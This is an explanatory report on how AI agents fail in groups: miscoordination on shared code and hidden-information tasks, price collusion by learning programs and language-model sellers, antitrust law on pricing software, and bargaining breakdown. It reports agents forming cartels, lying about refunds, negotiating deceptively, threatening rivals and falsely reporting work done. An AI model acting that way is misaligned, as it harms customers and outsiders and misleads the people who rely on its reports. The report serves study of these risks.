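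To fix this, Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles that tell agents to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. With these in their instructions, four models from different companies scored exactly 5 in every game of Cat & Dog, across all pairings. However, the principles made the agents too cautious in a ten-round version, where they had time to develop their own convention. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points without the principles and 50 with them.

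### Working on the same software

Agents that can talk to each other should find it easier to coordinate. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks. Each task involves two compatible features that usually require changes to overlapping code. Either one agent builds both features, or two agents build one each, working in separate copies of the code and exchanging messages. The researchers then merge the two copies and test the result.

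Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent working alone. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced clashes between their edits but didn't significantly improve their success rate. In one case, two agents carefully agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed the values that their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures and assigned each a main cause:

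- In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plans but worked as if they didn't exist.
- In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents communicated badly, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

Neither agent could see the other's copy of the code, so neither could verify that the other had done what it promised. One agent reported adding a check at a specific place in the code, but the check was missing after the merge. Human teams can usually see more of one another's work, so some of the loss comes from the set-up.

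Agents had a shared code repository in a larger study, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The company's Frontier Red Team gave each agent its own virtual machine, along with a forum where agents could talk. (Other experiments in the study concern price-fixing, conflicting instructions and agents' tendency to behave identically.)

In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Anthropic measured what share of the agents' proposed code changes made it into the main version. It also measured how much agents shared code, based on how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents.

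| Model | Were most changes merged? | Did agents share much code? |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | No, especially in large groups | They edited the same files, but their changes often clashed |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Yes | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Yes | Yes |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, and most were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files, which is a reasonable way to divide up some projects but avoids the problem of working together. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, had agents that worked together without clashing. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

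The games were bad whichever model built them. Anthropic attributed this partly to the models' poor taste, so the merge rates are better evidence about coordination than the quality of the games.

Groups did much better when their members did not depend on one another. In another experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings. The Mythos Preview group found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and around half of the flaws it found were in places the independent agents had not been told to search. In the places both searched, they found flaws at a similar cost. Both found only 12 of the same flaws, so the two methods complemented each other.

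Agents can also get in one another's way without editing the same files. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Whether this failure counts as miscoordination depends on whose jobs they were. If one company owned them all, it would be miscoordination, because the company would want its agents to take turns. If each agent served a different company, it would be closer to overfishing, since each agent could gain by asking more often than the rest. Anthropic suggested a forum where agents could agree on rules, but thought its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to collaborate.

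### Facts that nobody mentions

A group can also fail because its members know different things and don't tell one another. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows point to the wrong answer, and members can find the right one only by sharing the facts that only some of them know.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted these tasks for AI agents. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one fact that the others don't:

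- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

These facts together rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave North Hill, which people can still reach by road. No single fact settles the question, and the agents don't know that their information differs.

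Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. This gap shows that the groups' main problem was not an inability to reason about the facts. It doesn't measure how often AI teams go wrong in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately kept tasks that mislead agents at first.

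In further tests on 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent begin by revealing everything it knew, and the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 4% to 93%. Accuracy reached 80% without full disclosure when each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the strongest evidence before voting.

Adding a dissenter was less reliable. In another test, one agent told to disagree raised accuracy from 23% to 49% in GPT-4.1 groups but lowered it from 89% to 31% in Gemini 2.5 Flash groups.

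Anthropic ran its own version of the test, in which groups of four agents chose between two options in areas such as hiring and investment. Each model did the test 400 times. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts that all four agents knew were misleading. Single agents with all the facts were correct close to 100% of the time.

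People have the same weakness. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that human groups spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member knows. On three of Li and colleagues' tasks, human groups scored 39% after discussion, compared with 60% for individuals who had all the facts.

### Will better models solve the problem?

Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to become less common as agents improved, and there is a good theoretical reason to agree. As in the Stag Hunt, agents that want the same thing and can talk have strong reason to follow a plan that one of them announces. On this view, miscoordination results from limited capability, and ordinary progress will fix it.

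Some evidence suggests that these failures become less common as models become more capable. Newer Claude models merged far more of their code than older ones, and Mythos 5 closed most of the gap on hidden-profile tasks. In Cat & Dog, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of trials when it reasoned at length, but never when it reasoned briefly.

But newer models are not always better. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, while the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so in at most 11% of trials. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always played correctly. Li and colleagues likewise found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well it would do in a group. Anthropic concluded that coordination doesn't naturally follow from greater intelligence or from the alignment of individual agents.

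Some coordination failures would also remain however intelligent the agents were. If two perfect reasoners must choose the same lever from ten identical ones without communicating, they will match only one time in ten. A better model can learn to guarantee 5 points in Cat & Dog by removing the wall, but reliably scoring 10 requires a shared understanding of what the light means. The capability objection is therefore strongest when agents have time to talk and only need to raise the right facts, and weakest when strangers must act at once, as cars sometimes must.

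One-to-one alignment can describe only part of this. All of these agents could be aligned by Christiano's definition, even those that misjudged their partners. Some of their failures are individual mistakes. For example, if Alice uses the light with a stranger, she passes up a better option, and her principal has reason to complain. But when two agents choose different levers from an identical set, neither has made an avoidable mistake.

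A principal who owns all the agents can often fix miscoordination by giving them the same rules. Hayler and colleagues' written principles worked because every agent had the same text, but outside the laboratory, rival developers would have to agree on a shared text.

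## Collusion in markets: cooperation that harms outsiders

In collusion, agents cooperate successfully in a way that harms people outside the group. Suppose the agents for the two fishing companies agree on a quota. If the fish stock is in danger, the quota protects it and benefits customers in the long run, but if the stock is healthy, the quota only makes fish scarcer and more expensive. Each agent serves its company well in both cases. Only the customers are harmed in the second case, and none of the agents works for them.

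### Why sellers undercut each other

Economists often start from the Bertrand model, in which firms sell identical products and every customer buys from the cheapest. Suppose two shops, A and B, each pay $1 per drink, and 120 customers a day will each buy one if it costs no more than $2. If the shops charge the same price, they share the customers equally. The table gives their daily profits, with shop A's first.

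| | B charges $2.00 | B charges $1.99 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $2.00** | $60, $60 | $0, $118.80 |
| **A charges $1.99** | $118.80, $0 | $59.40, $59.40 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the undercutting doesn't stop at $1.99. Each shop can gain by charging $1.98, then $1.97, and so on. In equilibrium, both charge within two cents of the $1 that the drink costs them. They make almost no profit, and the customers keep nearly all of the $120 that the shops could have shared. Here a high price only moves money from customers to shops, but in most real markets it would also make some people stop buying, and what they lose wouldn't go to anyone else.

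Shops that meet every day have more to think about. Suppose each charges $2 until somebody undercuts, after which both charge $1 for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar of profit from the next round. A shop that keeps to $2 earns:

60 + 60δ + 60δ² + … = 60 / (1 − δ)

A shop that undercuts by a cent earns almost $120 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to $2 is at least as good if 60 / (1 − δ) ≥ 120, that is, if δ is at least 1/2.

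With n equal sellers and a total profit of Π per round, each gets Π/n by cooperating, or roughly Π once by undercutting. The condition is then:

(Π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, so δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers can sustain the high price if δ is at least 50%. The minimum rises to 67% for three sellers, 75% for four and 87.5% for eight. Collusion is harder with more sellers because each has a smaller share to lose and a larger share to gain by undercutting the others.

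Collusion also depends on how quickly sellers detect a price cut. If nobody notices the cut for k rounds, the cheat takes the whole market in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With two sellers and a δ of 0.9, sellers can sustain the high price if detection takes six rounds but not if it takes seven. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes shortens the delay, so it can make collusion more stable even if it is no better than a person at anything else.

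None of this predicts that sellers will collude. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth 99.97% of a dollar today, so under the formula about 3,800 sellers who set prices daily could keep the price high. Real cartels are much smaller because firms have to agree on a price, spot cheats and keep out newcomers. Charging $1 is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are.

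### Explicit and tacit collusion

Sellers collude explicitly when they communicate and agree on prices, or on who will serve which customers. They collude tacitly when each keeps its price high without any agreement, because it expects rivals to respond to a price cut by cutting theirs too. Customers pay the same either way, but competition law mostly forbids the agreement rather than the high price.

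People find tacit collusion difficult. Patient sellers can sustain any price between $1 and $2, so they have to settle on one and then interpret one another's moves, all without talking. Economists therefore expected tacit collusion mainly where there are few sellers and everyone can see the prices. Pricing algorithms could make it easier, and if they exchange no messages, there may be no evidence of an agreement for prosecutors to find.

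### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would collude without being told to. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. For each combination of the sellers' last prices, s, and each new price, a, the table holds an estimate Q(s, a) of long-run profit. After earning a profit π and reaching a new state s′, the program updates the estimate:

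new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × the highest Q available in s′]

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, and it does this less often over time.

In the main experiment, two sellers chose among 15 prices. Their products differed slightly, so a small price cut attracted only some of the rival's customers. With a cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was about 1.92. On a scale from the competitive profit (0%) to the joint maximum (100%), the programs typically reached 70–90%. Adding sellers weakened the effect, but three sellers still reached 64% and four reached 56%.

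Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn how to compete. They forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier levels. The programs had apparently learned something like a temporary version of the punishment in the repeated Bertrand game.

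They typically took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is about 2,300 years if prices change daily, or 19 months if they change every minute. A firm could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation first. But when Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn moved trained sellers to new opponents in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), collusion consistently broke down and prices returned to the competitive level. The sellers had adapted to their training partners, much as the self-play agents in Hanabi had. Collusion survived better when the researchers restricted the strategies the programs could learn.

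Abada and Lambin (2023) argued that some results that look collusive come from imperfect exploration. A program that stops experimenting too early may never discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Customers pay too much whether the cause is poor exploration or collusion, but the remedy may differ. Better exploration would lower prices in the first case but might not end a cartel that punishes cheats.

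Field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They used adoption by a station's brand to help isolate the software's effect, since stations that expect higher profits may be more likely to buy it.

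Average margins rose by about 9% after stations adopted the software, but stations with no rival nearby saw no increase. This suggests that the software was not simply better at judging what drivers would pay. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did. The rise began about a year after the second adoption, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other. The data cannot show what the programs had learned, or whether the two stations shared a supplier.

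### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, because their training data already includes descriptions of price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents into a market much like Calvano and colleagues' for 300 periods. The agents saw past prices and sales and could leave notes for themselves, but they could not talk to each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

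Prices rose well above the competitive level, and how far they rose depended on wording in the agents' instructions that a shop owner might consider unimportant. When the instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units, agents charged less than those without the reminder, though still more than competitive sellers would. Agents without the reminder wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars.

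Anthropic's 2026 study, which also tested agents on shared software, used newer models and more sellers. Three to eight agents played a Bertrand game in which each tried to maximise its own profit and paid the same wholesale price of 10. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

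Without communicating directly, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic described this as collusion too. But competing sellers of identical products also end up at the same price, so matching alone isn't proof. Anthropic's account omits the important figure, which is how far the matched price stayed above 10. The case for collusion is much clearer when the agents could talk.

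Anthropic thought collusion came easily partly because copies of one model tend to think alike, so the usual competition between them disappears. But thinking alike hurt the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, where they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### The vending-machine cartels

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, ran a longer and messier experiment. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, with the goal of ending with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines and can email and trade with one another. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, as in the Bertrand model.

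Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel with its competitors, as Sherry, in *An AI Ran a Simulated Vending Machine Business*, reported for the magazine *Inc.* Later models behaved differently from one another:

| Model | What Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Price cartels, lies about refunds, and control of supplies used to dictate a rival's prices |
| Opus 4.8 | Price cartels, but less often, and none of the other behaviour |
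| Fable 5 | More cartels than Opus 4.8, along with deceptive negotiation and attempts to control a rival |
| GPT-5.5 | No cartels in five Arena runs, despite invitations |

A change in training may explain the drop between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. The company found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8.

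Accounts differ on how much this achieved. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a blog post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that the lying, cartels and threats disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the lying stopped but price-fixing continued at a lower rate. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether rivals might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation's rules allowed "tacit price coordination", and agreed by email, which made the coordination explicit. It then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened price wars against sellers who broke price agreements.

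Without the training that Opus 4.7 had received, Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent suppliers about thirty times as much money and accepted prices roughly twice as high from genuine ones. The two models may also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show exactly what the training did.

Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a partial return to the earlier behaviour. Fable 5 started every cartel in the five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, while GPT-5.5 never did. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of those emails that were about coordination was more than twice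 as large.

A cartel can also benefit a seller that stays out of it, because that seller can undercut the others while they hold prices up. Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 in the Arena, although many things affect the final balance. A seller can do even better by arranging the cartel itself and then undercutting it. Reece (2026) quoted a TechCrunch account of a later simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals, who all bought drinks at $1.50, to charge at least $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14, which made it the cheapest seller and reduced its margin only from 65 to 64 cents. In another run, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price coordination but broke 11 truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

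These models often identified the setting as a simulation, and some reasoned that no real people would suffer, so it is uncertain how they would behave with real customers. Few other tests could answer this, because Anderson found that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards, apart from some basic ones for Opus 5.

### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. US courts have long held that rivals who merely watch and match one another's prices have not made an agreement. The leading algorithmic pricing case, against the software company RealPage, avoided the difficulty of showing an agreement because it concerned landlords who used the same product.

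In a complaint dated January 2025, the US Justice Department alleged that RealPage and six landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential information and use RealPage's software, which helps landlords set rents. The government and RealPage announced a settlement that November. Real Estate News (2025) listed its main terms. RealPage must:

- stop using competitors' non-public information to determine rents
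- stop training its models on data from active leases
- remove or redesign features that limit price decreases
- stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) presented these terms as a way to end practices that align rents among competing landlords. The terms still allow software that uses public prices. The department's later court papers define public data to include the asking price a property manager gives any genuine prospective renter.

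Starting in late 2022, renters brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has now approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). According to the official settlement website, the defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The case therefore produced no ruling on when shared pricing software breaks the law.

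Some government cases continue. In July 2026, a judge allowed the attorneys general of four states and Washington, D.C., to seek fines and injunctions against RealPage and landlords, but barred them from claiming compensation for residents because of the private settlements, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that in September a group of states argued in another court that the federal settlement had not ended their own claims. In 2025, California passed a law prohibiting the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and New York passed one restricting landlords' use of software that coordinates rents.

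European law has a similar gap. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms, and the European Commission's 2023 guidelines hold firms responsible for the prices their algorithms set. But a firm may still adapt independently to what its rivals do. Article 102 prohibits abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold together. *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, reports that the Commission adopted guidelines on 3 September 2026 under which shared pricing algorithms can help establish collective dominance. But dominance is not itself illegal, and the new guidelines concern conduct that shuts out competitors. They don't outlaw high prices that result from tacit collusion.

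### Could one-to-one alignment have named the failure?

Suppose an AI agent sets the prices at each of the two shops in the earlier example. If both agents keep charging $2, each principal gets $60 per day, the best average possible, so their welfare regret is zero. If the agents compete, the principals get almost nothing and the regret is nearly $60. The delegation game includes only the welfare of the principals, not their customers, so by its measure the cartel is a success and ordinary competition is a failure to cooperate. Checking each agent's alignment with its owner doesn't reveal the problem either, since each owner wanted profit and got it.

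Defenders of one-to-one alignment can reply that owners want lawful profit. Emailing rivals about prices exposes an owner to fines and lawsuits, so a competent, aligned agent would refuse to do it. This argument applies to many explicit cartels, but the threat of penalties protects customers only while the expected penalty is larger than the gain from colluding. Some owners would take the risk, and an agent that faithfully serves such an owner would collude for them.

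A firmer version of the reply is that an agent should obey the law whatever its owner wants. This is a sensible requirement for an AI system, and it would have prevented the vending-machine cartels if the agents had followed it. But it differs from Christiano's standard. The law protects people other than the principal, so an agent that puts the law first is no longer just trying to do what its principal wants. The simulated business wanted only money, so Andon Labs was applying this wider standard when it counted price-fixing as misaligned.

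A model that states the rule against price-fixing may still break it. Early in one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse to collude because of the risk of punishment rather than on ethical grounds, so it might collude if it expected to go unpunished.

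Even perfect obedience would not prevent tacit collusion. An agent that watches a public listings board and never undercuts anyone may break no law in the United States or the EU. It is also hard to write an instruction that would stop it. The agent has to be allowed to respond to its rivals' prices, because it could not compete otherwise. It could be told not to keep a price high merely because it expects rivals to do the same, but then compliance depends on its reasons, which a regulator who sees only the prices can't check.

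The agent could instead give direct weight to customers' interests and charge them $1. Its owner would then earn nothing and would probably buy a different agent, as users did in Willis and colleagues' simulations. If only one of the two shops in a market has such an agent, customers get the low price only while that shop stays in business.

### Enforcing rules in the market

The people who run a marketplace might stop a high price if neither the owners nor the law will. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared written instructions with rules that a program enforces in *Institutional AI*. They tested both in a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

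The set-up follows a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms each make two products. Each product's price is 100 minus half its total output. In one version, each firm's costs are 40 per unit for its cheaper product and 50 for the other. The firms can collude by dividing the market so that each makes only its cheaper product. Lin and colleagues found that in all ten runs with these costs, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents quickly moved towards this division without talking to each other.

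The table works out what different outputs would mean for one product's price and for each firm's total profit.

| | Output of cheaper producer | Output of other firm | Price | Profit per firm from both products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Full division at the most profitable output | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |
| Split that Lin and colleagues often saw | about 80 | about 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 |

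In the last row, the agents divided the market but produced so much that customers paid less than in the Nash equilibrium, and the firms gained nothing. Market division is therefore a sign of possible collusion, but it does not prove that customers lose.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. They ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements. In the first, the firms simply maximised profit. In the second, each agent's instructions included a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a monitoring program checked the firms' public output for signs of market division and applied penalties that the agents knew about in advance.

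The published set of rules, called a governance graph, lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active, and evidence of collusion moves it first to a warning, then to fines and finally to suspension. It can return to good standing when a penalty expires or when it earns credits for better behaviour. The program records every step in a log that nobody can edit. The program never changes a firm's output, so the agents still make their own decisions.

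The idea is to make collusion unprofitable. If p is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, S is the expected size of that penalty, and Δπ is a firm's extra profit per round from colluding, then the researchers' condition for deterrence is:

p × S ≥ Δπ

With the figures in the table, full division would earn each firm about 356 more per round than the Nash equilibrium. If the program penalises collusion half the time, the penalty must be at least 711 to deter it. It would have to be larger if firms could collude for several rounds before the program acted.

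The researchers graded each run for collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. Enforcement reduced the average grade from 3.1 to 1.8, and the share of severe cases from 50% to 5.6%. The written ban produced no reliable improvement. At least for these models, this weakens the case for expecting an agent to obey the law because its instructions tell it to.

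The grades warrant some caution because they measure how firms divide the market, not what customers pay. An 80–5 split would be graded severe, even though it lowered the price in Lin and colleagues' market. The monitoring program checks for much the same signs, so a firm could improve its grade by making a little of every product while keeping prices up. Some specialisation is also efficient, since it leaves each product to the firm that can make it more cheaply.

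Unlike cartel law, this kind of enforcement responds to results and does not need proof of an agreement, so it can reach tacit collusion. But it can also punish firms that specialise for innocent reasons, and it needs an operator who can see every firm's output and fine them all. A company that runs an online marketplace might be able to do both, but it may also take a percentage of every sale, which would give it less reason to want low prices.

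## Bargaining breakdown and conflict between agents

In a bargaining breakdown, agents with partly opposed goals fail to reach a deal that all of their principals would have preferred to the outcome. Agents that fix prices, by contrast, do reach a deal, but one that their customers would rather they hadn't. The fishing companies lost money because nobody could enforce a quota, but bargaining can break down even when someone would enforce any agreement, because the agents first have to reach one.

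Political scientists have studied the most destructive version of this problem, war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why two rational governments would ever fight. War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils it would produce.

Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100 to each. If they fight, each is equally likely to win all of it, and each loses 20 from the fighting. War is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 30 and 70. More generally, if the territory is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and fighting loses a for A and b for B, both prefer any split that gives A between p − a and p + b, and such a split exists whenever fighting causes any loss.

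Fearon proposed three reasons why countries might still fight. They may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to a settlement, or the stakes may be impossible to divide. Clifton doubted the last reason, citing an argument by Robert Powell. If A and B agree on the odds, they can run a simulated war that both trust and give the whole territory to the simulated winner. Each then expects 50, instead of the 30 it would expect from a real war. This works only if the loser honours the result, so the underlying problem is commitment rather than indivisible stakes.

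### What the other side doesn't know

Now suppose A may have a secret weapon. If it does, it wins with probability 80%, so war is worth 60 to A and nothing to B. B thinks there is a 25% chance that A has the weapon, and can make one final offer. (Assume that A accepts any offer at least as good as fighting.)

| B offers A | Who accepts? | What B gets |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, with or without the weapon | 40 |
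| 30 | A without the weapon | 70 if A accepts and 0 if they fight, or 52.5 on average |

B does better on average by offering 30, so the countries fight one time in four. When they do, A gets 60 and B gets nothing, although a split of 75 to 25 would have been better for both. A cannot prevent this just by announcing that it has the weapon, because A would gain from saying so even without the weapon.

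A mediator could keep the peace here by giving A 60 in every case, since B would still get more than it could expect from war. But lower costs of war can rule out this settlement too. If war costs each side only 5, A with the weapon expects 75 from fighting, which leaves at most 25 for B. B would refuse, because it expects 37.5 from war on average. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay proved a more general result, which Clifton included in his agenda. They showed that when each side's strength is private but both know the costs of war and how strength affects the odds, a settlement that always avoids war exists only if those costs are high enough. AI systems that lower the costs of war could therefore make peace harder to arrange.

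The same problem arises in ordinary trade. Suppose one agent is selling a used bicycle and another wants to buy it. The bicycle is worth between $0 and $100 to each principal, with every value equally likely, and only that principal's agent knows the value. Each agent submits a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

If both agents were honest, they would trade whenever the bicycle was worth more to the buyer than to the seller. But the buyer's agent can gain by offering less than the bicycle is worth to the buyer. If it is worth $60 to the buyer and the seller's agent is honest, an honest offer of $60 gains the buyer $9 on average, while an offer of $40 gains $12. The lower offer misses some deals but gets a better price on the rest. The seller's agent has a similar reason to ask for too much.

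In one equilibrium, the buyer's agent offers two-thirds of what the bicycle is worth to the buyer, plus $8.33, and the seller's agent asks for two-thirds of what it is worth to the seller, plus $25. If the bicycle is worth $60 to the buyer and $45 to the seller, the offer is $48.33 and the asking price is $55, so they don't trade, although both buyer and seller would have gained at $52. These agents trade only if the bicycle is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the possible gains, because the trades they miss are the least valuable ones.

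Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can ensure that every worthwhile trade happens if both sides can walk away, each acts in their own interest, and nobody subsidises the trade. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller whose private values are independent and have overlapping ranges. They also showed that when values are spread evenly, as in this example, no procedure produces larger average gains than the equilibrium above.

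The theorem doesn't apply if both sides already know that a trade is worthwhile. If the bicycle were always worth less than $40 to the seller and more than $60 to the buyer, both would always accept a fixed price of $50. The loss also shrinks in large markets, where one agent's exaggeration has little effect on the price.

As with the fishing companies, one-to-one alignment cannot capture the remaining loss, because a more honest agent would have cost its principal money. Consulting the principals wouldn't help, since they have the same reason to exaggerate.

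### Commitments that collide

A settlement can also fail because one side can't promise to keep it. Suppose everyone knows that A will have its new weapon next year. War is worth 30 to B today but will be worth nothing next year. A may offer to leave B half of the territory forever, but once A is stronger, nothing will force it to keep that promise. B may therefore attack now, although both sides would prefer a promise that A could not break.

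AI systems might be able to make credible promises, for example by letting others inspect their code, but the same ability would make their threats more credible. In the usual analysis of a single encounter, the target can ignore a threat that would also hurt the agent carrying it out, because a rational agent gains nothing by following through once the target has refused. Clifton pointed out that this reasoning fails if the agent has already removed its option to back down.

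Threats may also be credible without any special device. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about the money would accept even a tiny share, but people typically reject unfair offers. Clifton thought that AI systems with human overseers, or with humanlike habits from their training, might do the same. Their threats would then be credible, and they might carry them out.

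If neither driver in Chicken can commit, then with Clifton's payoffs, one equilibrium is for each to go straight one time in ten. They then crash in one game out of a hundred, and each gets −0.1 on average. Each would rather be the first to commit to going straight and get 1, but if both commit, they crash.

Daniel Kokotajlo called the resulting contest a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Each agent wants to bind itself before its rival does, so it has reason to act before thinking carefully. It may even have reason to avoid learning about its rival, because if it discovers that the rival has already committed, its best response is to give in, whereas an agent that never finds out may get its way. Two intelligent agents could therefore make their most important decisions when they know the least. The race could also start before they meet, if each can predict how the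 other will reason.

An agent could try to protect itself by ignoring any commitment that a rival made to exploit it. If rivals know this, they have less reason to make such commitments. But never giving in is also a commitment, and two agents that disagree about what counts as exploitation can still end up in conflict.

Intent alignment does not remove the incentive to commit first, because a principal who wants concessions may tell her agent to commit early, and an obedient agent will do so. If the agents control weapons and act too quickly for anyone to intervene, the result could be what Paul Scharre calls a flash war.

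### Two ideas of fairness

Agents can miss a deal even if they hide nothing, make no threats and sincerely want to cooperate. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Riché and colleagues argued that researchers had mostly studied games with a single cooperative outcome that everyone can accept. The fishing companies' game is one of these, because the obvious deal is for both to fish less. In many real negotiations, several deals are Pareto-optimal, and each side prefers a different one.

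Suppose two agents can agree on one of three deals for their principals, A and B, who both get nothing if there is no deal.

| Deal (A's payoff, B's payoff) | Sum | Product | Lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3 | **13** | 30 | 3 |
| 7, 5 | 12 | **35** | 5 |
| 5.5, 5.5 | 11 | 30.25 | **5.5** |

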